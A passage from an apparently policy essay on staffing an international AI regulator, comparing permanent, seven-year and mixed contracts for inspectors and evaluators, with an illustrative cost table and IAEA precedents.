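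Contracts that need renewal are worse than a single long term. An inspector with a two-year contract has to impress whoever decides on the next one, and a powerful state may influence that person. An open-ended contract that is easy to end has a similar weakness. Pierre Goldschmidt, a former head of IAEA safeguards, proposed in a Carnegie Endowment article (2010) that after a year's probation, new staff could choose an open-ended contract that the agency could end at any time with notice. That might attract specialists who dislike the seven-year limit. In a regulator, though, it would leave every inspector as exposed as Bustani was, unless the agency had to give a reason that a tribunal could review.

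The table compares three ways to staff the illustrative agency, assuming that a tenth of staff leave voluntarily each year and every replacement needs six months' training.

| Staff | Departures a year | Training cost a year | Main advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All permanent | 40 | $5.0 million | Long memory, no need to please a next employer | Technical skills go out of date |
| All on seven-year terms | 77 | $9.6 million | Recent experience, more openings for other countries | Lost knowledge, staff always looking for work |
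| 160 permanent, 240 on seven-year terms | 62 | $7.8 million | Each job can have the contract that suits it | Resentment between the two groups |

Retraining can offset some of the risk in the first row. If each of the 80 specialists spent a month a year learning new methods, the agency would lose 6.7 person-years of work, worth $3 million at their full cost with the supplement. An agency with only permanent staff would then spend $8 million a year on training, still less than one that replaced everybody. But a month of courses is a poor substitute for having recently trained a frontier model, and the companies are unlikely to let a regulator's staff practise on their models.

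A mix of permanent and fixed-term staff therefore seems best. Lead inspectors, chip accountants, security officers and treaty lawyers should be able to stay until retirement. Most frontier evaluators could serve a non-renewable seven-year term, alongside a few one-year fellows. The agency should let a small number of evaluators stay permanently, so that some staff remember why it stopped trusting older tests.

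The regulator would also have to choose fairly which staff to keep long-term. Zhang and Inomata heard of two IAEA employees who were equally competent and equally needed. Because the share of long-term contracts was fixed, one got a contract and the other had to leave, with no convincing explanation. The regulator could avoid this by deciding in advance which posts are permanent and saying so in the job advertisements. Staff would then know from the start how long they could stay, and no government could offer to help them stay longer.
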